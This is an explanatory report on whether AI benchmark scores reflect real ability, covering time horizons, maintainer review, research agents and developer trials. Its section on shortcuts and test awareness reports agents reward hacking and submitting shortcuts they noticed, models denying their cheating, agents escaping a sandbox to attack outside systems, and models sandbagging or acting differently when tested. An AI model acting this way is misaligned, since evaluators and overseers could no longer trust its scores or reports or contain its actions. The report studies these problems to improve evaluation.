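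Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30, so extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. One possible reason is that, on 5- to 15-minute tasks, contractors spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Some of the rapid growth in time horizon from GPT-4 (3.6 minutes) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (an hour) may therefore have required less improvement than the chart suggests.

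METR's defence is strongest for the question it set out to answer, which is how fast agents are improving over many years. A manager deciding what to delegate this month needs to know how long a task agents can finish now, and the errors fully affect that figure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-based estimates with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 and 41 times longer than the companies' own figures. Some of that gap may come from how Naam made the estimates. METR had not measured those models directly, so Naam used their scores on a general capability index.

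### Time horizons and clinical work

METR has not published a time horizon for clinical work, and it is unclear whether anyone else has. METR's main suite covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Horizons differ so much between domains that a software horizon is not a sound basis for estimating how many hours of a doctor's work an agent could do.

To measure a clinical horizon, researchers would have to time clinicians on the same cases as the agents, from one-minute tasks to work that takes days. They would also have to check that longer tasks are harder for agents. *MedAgentBench* provides some evidence that they are, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much worse on tasks with more steps. But in *HealthAgentBench*, agents did well at building predictive models, which could take a person many hours, and badly at labelling chest CT scans, which a radiologist can read in minutes. A curve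 fitted to such a mixture of tasks might be almost flat, which would make its 50% point nearly meaningless.

Hospital work is also long in a way that METR's definition deliberately excludes. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work. By the same rule, much of a shift with twelve patients would count as a series of short tasks. A horizon measured on those tasks one at a time would miss failures caused by the workload, such as Claude Opus 5's guesses on the long list of calculations.

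## Checking for shortcuts, leaked answers and awareness of the test

METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat, and other benchmark scores can have the same problem. An agent may take a *shortcut*, passing without doing the work the task was meant to test. It may have seen the answer in training or find it during the run, which evaluators call *contamination*. It may also do the work honestly but recognise that it is being tested, and behave differently in a real job.

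### Shortcuts planted as bait

Researchers often call it reward hacking when an agent exploits a shortcut. Reward hacking is hard to measure because evaluators may not know which shortcuts their tasks contain. In *BaitBench*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by planting shortcuts in three small machine-learning tasks.

In each task, the agent gets a table of numbers and writes a program that predicts one column from the others. It can score its predictions on a public test set any number of times. The researchers then score the final program on a hidden test set where the shortcut doesn't work. A large drop from the public score suggests that the program relied on the shortcut.

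One task has several rows from each source, such as a user or a device. By design, 40% of the variation in the target depends on the other columns, 40% on the source and 20% on chance. The same sources appear in the training data and the public test set, so a program that looks up a source's earlier values can explain about 75% of the variation, while one that uses only the other columns can explain at most 40%. The hidden test set contains only new sources, so the lookup doesn't help there. In another task, every row of the public test set has near copies in the training data with the same answer. The answers in the last task are coin flips, so an honest agent would report that there is nothing to predict.

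The researchers planned 180 runs for each of seven agents. In half of the runs, the instructions included a validity rule that a gain doesn't count if it depends on leaked answers, duplicates or overlapping sources. Two language-model judges read each run, and on average they classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking.

| Agent | Reward hacking without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
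| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |

The rule nearly names the planted shortcuts, yet it lowered the overall shortcut rate by only 6.2 points, and most of that drop came from GPT-5.4. DeepSeek's rise could be chance. Kimi's rate is low partly because it recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs. The rule had more effect on what agents wrote. Among agents that took the shortcut both with and without the rule, the share that openly questioned the method rose from 9.7% without the rule to 26.5% with it, but they still submitted it.

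Asking agents to reflect didn't help either. In a smaller test, four agents had to label each experiment valid, invalid or unsure, give a reason, and never keep one they had marked invalid. Among runs with at least one recorded experiment, the rate was 56.3%, compared with 55.6% without the labels. Prasad and colleagues tried this because a single instruction to log experiments had seemed to eliminate cheating in a pilot, from two of three runs to none of three, but the pilot was evidently too small to rely on.

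The 57.1% covers more than deliberate cheating, because the judges' instructions also count a program as reward hacking if its code contains no exploit but its score collapses on the hidden set. Some standard prediction methods would also pick up near copies automatically. Both judges flagged 681 runs, and in 404 of these the agent had named the shortcut or questioned the method. The score is misleading whether or not the agent meant to cheat, but an agent that overlooks a flaw needs better methods, while one that notices it and submits anyway needs supervision.

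The coin-flip task had a much lower rate (16.3%) than the tasks with shared sources (82.5%) and near copies (72.5%). The judges also disagreed most on this task. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) reduces the need for such judges by building shortcuts that a program can detect into command-line tasks. All of these tests tempt the agent by giving it a single number to improve. Agents may cheat less when an expert will read the work, and one shadow evaluation found no significant reward hacking.

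### Large differences between models

Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security startup Gray Swan, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of 20 models, at 0.8%, and Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 14.1% for the older Claude Opus 5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

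The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the leaders' order is uncertain, but chance can't explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan's idea of cheating is also broader than BaitBench's. In one of Gray Swan's examples, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file another team was still using.

Such differences can distort a leaderboard. Suppose 20% of a benchmark's tasks contain a shortcut, and two equally capable agents can each solve half of the tasks without using one. If the first agent takes the shortcut in 62.8% of the cases where it would otherwise fail, it scores about 56%. If the second does so in 0.8% of those cases, it scores about 50%.

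Asking the agent whether it cheated is a poor check. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it. Broken tasks may make the problem worse. AISI says that when it accidentally made one task impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems and set off a security alert.

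Cheating can also spread between agents that share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents. It found that 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% did so even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Evaluators should therefore clear shared notes between runs and remove rejected cheats from the record instead of just labelling them.

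### The whole path from task to score

BaitBench puts its shortcuts in the data, but agents can also find shortcuts in files, tools, feedback or the grader. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that a score is evidence of an ability only if an agent needs that ability to succeed. Task validity already requires this of the task itself, and they extend the requirement to everything the agent can see or change between starting the task and being scored. They call this *protocol validity*. A benchmark lacks it if the agent can download the solution, for example, even if the dataset and metric are sound.

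In their account, a score becomes misleading when the benchmark exposes a shortcut, the agent uses it, and the grader gives credit for the result. If an agent opens a hidden answer file but doesn't use it, its score is still sound. An agent can also get a misleading score without breaking a rule, since an ordinary web search can be enough. A faulty grader can produce a misleading score even when the agent does nothing, as when WildClawBench, a test of long real-world tasks, gave full marks to an empty submission.

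To test real benchmarks, the researchers had a language model examine the records of 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks and cite evidence for each link in this chain. It found a problem in 431 runs, 331 of them on the Frontier Science benchmark. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 had passed 494 of 960 attempts on that benchmark, but in most of the 331 flagged passes the agent had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. Excluding the flagged passes would lower the pass rate from 51% to 17%. The true rate may be even lower, because in a check against human labels the reviewing model caught only 29 of 38 copied solutions, though it also wrongly flagged two of 12 honest ones.

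The other results show less about how common the problem is. Five of the audited sets consisted of runs that already looked suspicious. Another five had no findings, but four of those are internal tests at Tencent, where some of the researchers work. Private tasks may well be harder to look up, but outsiders can't confirm that these are.

Shao and colleagues measure the damage as the score with the shortcut minus the score without it:

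G = S(exploit) − S(intended).

Five cases had scores both with and without the shortcut. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference between the two scores (G) ranged from 0.447 to 1.00. The largest difference came from the empty submission. In a task about working out cause and effect from data, the order of the variables hinted at the answer, and using that order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639. The smallest difference came from Frontier Science, where runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the rest averaged 0.403. That comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment that blocked access to the paper, since the two groups of runs may differ in other ways. The five cases show how much one shortcut can inflate a score, but not how much a typical score is inflated.

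Whether looking up the paper is a fault depends on what the score is meant to measure. A researcher who finds a published solution has often done the job well. A useful test from NIST is whether the agent used information that would be unavailable in the real situation the benchmark imitates. By that standard, a high score on Frontier Science is reasonable evidence that an agent can find an existing answer, but poor evidence that it can answer an open question.

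### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

Agents can also learn a benchmark's answers during training, a problem called contamination. OpenAI, which created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 from an earlier set of real software bugs, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

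At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for fixes to bugs it never described. Even a perfect engineer would therefore struggle to pass about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. Epoch AI had previously estimated the error rate at 5% to 10%. If OpenAI is right, a model relying on skill alone should score at most about 84%, so a much higher score would be a warning sign. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

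GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't mention, and the model recalled in its reasoning when later versions of the software had introduced it. Contamination is especially misleading on such tasks, because a model that has seen the original fix can meet requirements that nobody could infer from the description.

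OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about what they remembered. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the human-written fix or exact details of the task description. Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only the task's ID number. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how much that raised their scores.

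OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because it had found much less contamination there. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later retracted this advice. In eight months, the best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of the tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

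If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of that 80.3% came from broken ones. Some of those passes probably happened because the tests check too little, a flaw the engineers found in 9.4% of tasks. Others may come from good guesses or from memory, which this audit didn't measure.

### Papers, patient data and the available remedies

Tasks made from published papers carry the same risk as tasks made from public code. The solution to a replication task is in the paper, and a model may have read it in training along with later work that discusses it. The 304 diagnostic cases that Nori and colleagues used had all appeared in a medical journal. Public patient datasets often contain outcomes as well as histories, and researchers publish code and results based on them. A model may therefore have learned the usual answers even if it has never seen a particular patient's record,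 and removing names from the data doesn't prevent this.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it doesn't solve |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden labels | Reading answers in the test files | Answers from memory or the web |
| No web access | Looking answers up during the run | Answers from memory |
| Unpublished sources | Memory and look-ups, as long as nobody leaks the tasks | Outsiders can't inspect the tasks |
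| Fresh tasks | Memory, until developers train newer models | Difficulty can change between versions |

Hiding the answers takes little effort, and a written rule against using them is no substitute. BaitBench left the answers to its public test set readable and told agents not to use them, but in the coin-flip task agents frequently read them and used them to compare models. *HealthAgentBench* keeps its answers in a separate container. Epoch AI deletes the part of each software project's history after the bug report, because it contains the human fix.

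Blocking the web makes research tasks less realistic, since searching the literature is part of the job. As a compromise, ResearchGym gave agents a search tool with a cutoff date and a list of blocked addresses. Any block also has to withstand agents' attempts to get around it. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark in July 2026 escaped a sandbox that was supposed to be offline and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets.

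Unpublished sources are the strongest protection for research tasks that need the web, but they are expensive. OpenAI points to GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. For public benchmarks, OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings, which are unusual pieces of text that work only if developers use them to filter the files out of their training data.

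Fresh tasks suit fields that constantly produce new material, such as software or journal articles. But a change in results may come from the new tasks rather than the models, as happened when METR expanded its time-horizon suite.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent can do a task honestly in a test and still behave differently at work. *Evaluation Awareness* (O'Brien) describes models that deliberately do badly on tests of ability (sandbagging) and models that appear safer and more cooperative than they are. This is possibly because training rewards a model for whatever a grader approves of, so it may learn to look for signs of a grader. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that models search for grading scripts and reason about what the grader wants. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers reduced a model's awareness of the test and decreased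 when they raised it.

Hobbhahn reports that awareness of being tested rose from 1–2% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20.6% in some experimental models. According to O'Brien, research by OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic has shown that leading models can already reliably tell tests from real use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in pre-release tests, several properties that let people monitor AI systems appear to be weakening. If a model can tell that it is in a safety test, its good behaviour there is weak evidence that it will behave well elsewhere.

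The effect of test awareness on a work benchmark probably depends on what the benchmark measures. Awareness gives an agent little reason to calculate a potassium dose differently, but it could have more effect on whether the agent admits a mistake, stays within its permissions or checks an order twice. Clinical simulations contain plenty of clues that they are tests, such as colleagues who never answer and a blood glucose of 113.76. Builders can remove the obvious clues, but a model may still recognise a test without mentioning it in the transcript.

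### A procedure for checking passes

These checks take little time compared with building a benchmark, and they don't require the evaluator to know in advance which shortcuts exist.

1. Run a do-nothing agent, which would have caught the empty submission in WildClawBench as well as the fault in τ-bench. Repair every task that it passes before testing a real agent.

2. Read transcripts of successes as well as failures. People naturally read the failures to find out what went wrong, but an unearned pass looks like good work until someone reads how the agent got it. CAISI, the AI centre within NIST, built a tool that searches old transcripts for cheating, and people then confirmed each case it reported. Such tools miss things, so also read a random sample of the passes they didn't flag. If 59 randomly chosen passes all turn out to be sound, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such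 passes are unearned.

3. State how the score treats unearned passes. If an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks and cheated on 15 of them, counting those as failures gives 45%. Leaving them out gives 45 of 85, or 53%. The lower figure is safer for a decision about use, although the agent might have managed some of the 15 honestly.

4. Rerun the agent on altered tasks. In the potassium example, changing this morning's result from 3.1 to 3.3 changes the correct dose from 40 mEq to 20, and changing it to 3.7 means that the agent should order nothing. An agent that reads the chart and applies the rule will adjust, while one that has memorised the answer will still order 40. For research tasks, new data from the same source does the same job. Send a reference solution through the grader for each altered task, and rerun the originals at the same time, because an altered task may be harder or broken and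 scores vary from run to run. If the score still falls clearly, the size of the fall is an estimate of how much the original score owed to shortcuts or memory.

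## Comparing research scores with real research

Even a pass that survives these checks comes from a task that benchmark builders simplified so they could grade it. Researchers have begun to put back parts of the real job, such as a maintainer who has to keep working with the code, a question nobody has answered yet, or a person who can step in when the agent gets stuck. Most of these studies found a gap between the models' scores and their usefulness, though mathematics is a large exception.

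### The same code, judged by its maintainers

The smallest change to a benchmark is to keep its tasks and replace the grader. METR did this in March 2026 with SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs that has since lost its value for testing new models, partly through contamination. Four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 code changes by five AI models. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change into the project's main code, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written it.

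Such decisions are partly a matter of taste. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this correction, merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores, rather than 35, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

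The correction is sensible but rough. With only 47 human changes, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted rate in the example between 43% and 63%. METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty. The human changes may also have had an advantage, because they had already been reviewed once and a maintainer might have recognised some of them.

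Maintainers rejected some changes only because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, and others because they didn't fix the bug or broke something else. METR also asked how close each change was to something the maintainer would merge. Counting changes that were more than 80% of the way there as passes gave nearly the same result, so minor objections can't account for most of the gap.

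The test results also didn't reliably show how the models differed. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 bugs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of Opus 4's work, mainly because many of the additional fixes that passed were poorly written. GPT-5 passed about as often as Opus 4 but wrote noticeably worse code than the Anthropic models.

The main objection to the study is that the agents submitted each change only once, whereas a human contributor usually reads the maintainer's comments and tries again. METR accepts this and doesn't claim that the agents lacked the ability to satisfy a maintainer. It thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The study therefore measured the quality of first drafts. How much that matters depends on how much work it takes to comment on them, and METR suggests comparing how long agents and people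 take to reach a finished change. The review was lenient in one respect, since METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally expect a contributor to write.

The bugs were also small, with human fixes averaging about 17 lines. METR had earlier reviewed one model's attempts at 18 larger tasks, where the human changes averaged more than 500 lines. The agent's code often passed the tests, but METR very rarely found it fit to merge. The gap between passing tests and being fit to merge may therefore grow with the size of the job, although METR's own staff did that review and the sample was tiny.

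It isn't clear whether the gap is growing. Merge rates rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrinks to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, among models that led the field when they were released. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old.

### Six days on an unanswered question

Research often starts with much less guidance than software repair, where a bug report describes the problem and a maintainer knows what a good repair looks like. Some developers have tested agents on open-ended research by sending AI-written papers to blind peer review, and one such paper got into the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, object that a developer can submit many papers and announce only the acceptances.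 Conference decisions are also noisy. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them.

Kirgis and colleagues ran shadow evaluations on two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, with the papers' authors as graders. One paper was about how far people can control the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike the data it was built for. The agents could not look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

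The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. For each question, it had $3,000 to spend on running its language model. It also had graphics processors for experiments, a computer, access to the open web and several AI reviewers to criticise its drafts. The authors helped set the budgets. The researchers extended the deadline from five days to six, repaired a fault in the scaffold and asked for a more readable rewrite, but otherwise did not intervene.

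The agents handled the engineering well, but their papers did badly. The agents surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of hours of experiments and compiled complete papers. In one run, four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, and the agent found the cause and fixed it. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get caught in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve.

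| Criterion | Personas | Predictions from tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |

Both graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable, and similar to their own early ideas. The trouble came when those hypotheses ran into difficulty. From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures:

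- Poor judgement about what a publishable paper requires. The agents tested ideas on small datasets that were artificial or that they had picked by hand, and then presented weak negative results as substantial findings.
- Uncreative responses to criticism. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections the authors made later. The agents mostly replied by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.
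- Failure to back out of dead ends. The agent working on tables discarded six approaches in the first 14 hours. With more than four days left, it decided to argue that no such detector could exist and never tried another approach.
- Poor awareness of time and money. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. One declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its reviewer had rejected the paper again.
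- Drift away from instructions. The personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both papers ran past a nine-page limit, which would have disqualified them before any reviewer read them.

Agents in ResearchGym showed a similar tendency to settle on the first approach that ran, so reading the logs from a benchmark with a fixed metric can also reveal this habit.

To check whether OpenClaw had caused the failures, the researchers repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent had the opposite budget problem, spending its $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses and had little left to properly test the one it chose. It found a real dataset of the right kind, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial ones, but it too ran underpowered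 experiments and contributed nothing new. A fault in one scaffold therefore seems unlikely to explain the failures.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders were far from neutral. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have influenced how they read the logs. I expect a biased reviewer to turn a borderline paper into a weak reject more easily than a good paper into a strong reject.

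 Bias is therefore unlikely to explain scores of 1 and 2 on its own.

A bigger gap in the design is that no person attempted the same question in six days. The original authors took months and used far more computing power, so the study compares the agents with a finished paper rather than with what a good researcher could do in a week. The agents also had to submit a paper even if nothing had worked. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, since the agents didn't use all the time they had.

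Newer models now outperform both models in the study. The researchers plan to repeat it on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, though they could not test Fable 5 the first time because Anthropic limits its work in frontier AI research. Newer models also show some signs of better judgement. For example, they designed better AI evaluations in METR's November tests.

### Agents at work inside AI companies

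Researchers who use agents every day choose which tasks to delegate, correct the agent when it goes wrong and keep whatever is useful, rather than leaving it alone with a question for six days. OpenAI has published estimates of how often its agents succeed when used this way. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October 2026 agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

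These rates are much lower than time horizons would suggest. Models such as GPT-6 Astra reportedly have a horizon of about a working week. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two October figures, with each band placed at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours), gives a horizon of about 2.2 hours, roughly 18 times shorter. The fit is crude because it uses only two points, and OpenAI's researchers probably used a mixture of models. The two measures also define failure differently, since OpenAI doesn't count a task as completed unaided if a researcher steps in to save time, even if the agent would eventually have finished it. Still, tasks inside a company depend on unfamiliar systems and unstated preferences that METR's self-contained tasks leave out, which could easily explain a good part of the difference.

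Success varied just as much by type of work. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI estimated the success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Some of that difference may come from the length or difficulty of the tasks. But a manager who knew only the average would delegate too little of the monitoring and too much of the coding.

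The estimates in OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), rely on an AI classifier to judge whether each task succeeded, and they exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents fail more often on those tasks, the estimates are too high. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The November figures use an updated method.

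Researchers also decide which tasks enter the sample. As they learn what agents are good at, they may hand over more suitable tasks, and the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same. They may also start assigning harder tasks, which would hide real improvement. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI warns against reading the rise as purely a change in ability. Neither version of the figure measures the share of all research tasks an agent could do, because nobody records the tasks that researchers kept for themselves.

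OpenAI's data on agent use give some idea of which work people still do themselves. The September report sorts the work into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Use of agents grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. Agents seem to have taken over much of the troubleshooting. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. The drop in attendance is useful evidence because it shows what help people stopped needing without anyone having to grade the agents' work.

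It is harder to establish whether all this makes research faster. In a survey, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents. Such answers show how much people value the tools, but METR (2026) has criticised Anthropic for basing part of a risk report on a staff survey, citing the small sample, the coarse questions and how hard it is for people to give calibrated answers to such questions.

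METR tried to measure the speed of research more directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate, that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. It guesses that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI.

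For an AI company, better models are the product of research, so this estimate comes closer to measuring results than a count of finished tasks. But it rests on an index built from benchmark scores. If those scores overstate real ability by a growing amount, the estimate also overstates the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of the rest of the assessment because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

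In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests. A low rate of follow-up could mean that the answers were good or that people accepted them without checking, and we can't tell which from the messages alone.

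### Developers with and without AI

None of the company figures show what the same people would have achieved without AI. METR's trials with software developers do, because METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools. The developers had listed these tasks beforehand from their own open-source projects.

In *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time*, Rogelberg (2026) reports that the first trial ran from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who expected AI to save them time. Their tasks took 19% longer with AI, even though the best models of the time could fix 40% to 52% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

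The merge study suggests how both results could be true. Suppose a model's code passes the tests 46% of the time and maintainers would accept half of those passes, so that 23% of attempts are ready to use. Let c be the time a developer spends instructing the model and checking its work, as a share of the time the task takes by hand. If the developer starts again by hand whenever the attempt isn't usable, the average time per task is c + 0.77. AI saves time only if c is below 0.23, and a c of 0.42 would produce the 19% slowdown. Real developers also repair partly good attempts, so this overstates the time lost to failures. But it shows why a model that solves nearly half of a benchmark can still slow down someone who knows the code well.

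METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives the following estimates.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Original developers, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

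The second trial's results suggest that AI saves time, but both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to work without AI half the time. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

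Holding back a few such tasks can hide most of the benefit. For example, a developer might have nine tasks that each take 5 hours by hand and 4% less with AI, plus one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. If the developer submits only the nine, the trial measures a 4% saving. Over all ten tasks, AI cuts the total from 65 hours to about 45, a saving of 30%.

For this reason, METR thinks the true saving was probably larger than its estimates. The size is hard to judge, also because some developers ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken, and some wrote better documentation or more tests in one condition than in the other. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and trials that assign each developer to work either with or without AI throughout. Each option has a drawback. Fixed tasks, for instance, stop developers from choosing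 what to submit but are less realistic than letting them work on their own projects.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

In a biology laboratory, a person has to carry out a model's advice by hand, whereas the developers could paste its code into a file and run it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help people with very little laboratory experience do this hands-on work.

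Researchers randomly assigned 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, to work with the internet alone or with the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and assessors who didn't know each person's group judged the results. The main measure was the share of participants who completed a core set of three tasks.

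Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the set, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The researchers had chosen the models for their performance on biology benchmarks, a type of test on which leading models had already outscored experts. Such scores evidently didn't translate into a large advantage for beginners.

However, the trial had only nine completions in all, too few to detect a moderate effect in either direction. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. People with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but that interval also includes a ratio of 1, meaning no effect. The trial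 by Hong and colleagues is therefore good evidence against a dramatic benefit from mid-2025 models, but much weaker evidence against a modest one. Newer models could give different results.

The trial also tested something different from the benchmarks. A benchmark question is complete and well phrased, and the task ends when the model answers. A beginner has to notice what to ask, describe the problem accurately and then act on the reply. If those steps caused most of the failures, a model could score perfectly on the questions and still have only a small effect in the laboratory.

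### Open problems in mathematics

In mathematics, AI's real achievements now match its test scores. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed that had been among the field's most famous unsolved problems. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that the news unsettled many people in the AI industry. OpenAI has also published new results on other problems that mathematicians and computer scientists had long left unsolved. Some are in geometry and cryptography, and others are in complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires.

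Models that succeeded on competition problems went on to solve open problems as well. In 2025 it was reasonable to consider competition success poor evidence of research ability, because competition problems have known solutions that fit into a few hours and open problems may have none. But a forecast based on the general rule that benchmark scores overstate real ability would have been badly wrong in this case.

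One reason is that a proof can be checked. If every step follows from the ones before, the theorem is true, however unusual the proof and however many earlier attempts failed. Proof assistants, programs that verify each step of a proof written in a formal language, can do much of this checking automatically. If an agent has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, it has a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 attempts, and the checker picks out the valid proof. If an agent wrote 300 research papers and three were good, someone would have to read them all to find those three. An agent's usefulness in mathematics can therefore depend on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, while a maintainer or a doctor mostly experiences pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

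Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable judge of research quality could also drive rapid progress through reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model practises and is rewarded for good results. They can't tell whether their AI reviewers are reliable enough for this, because the reviewers saw only bad papers and may reject everything.

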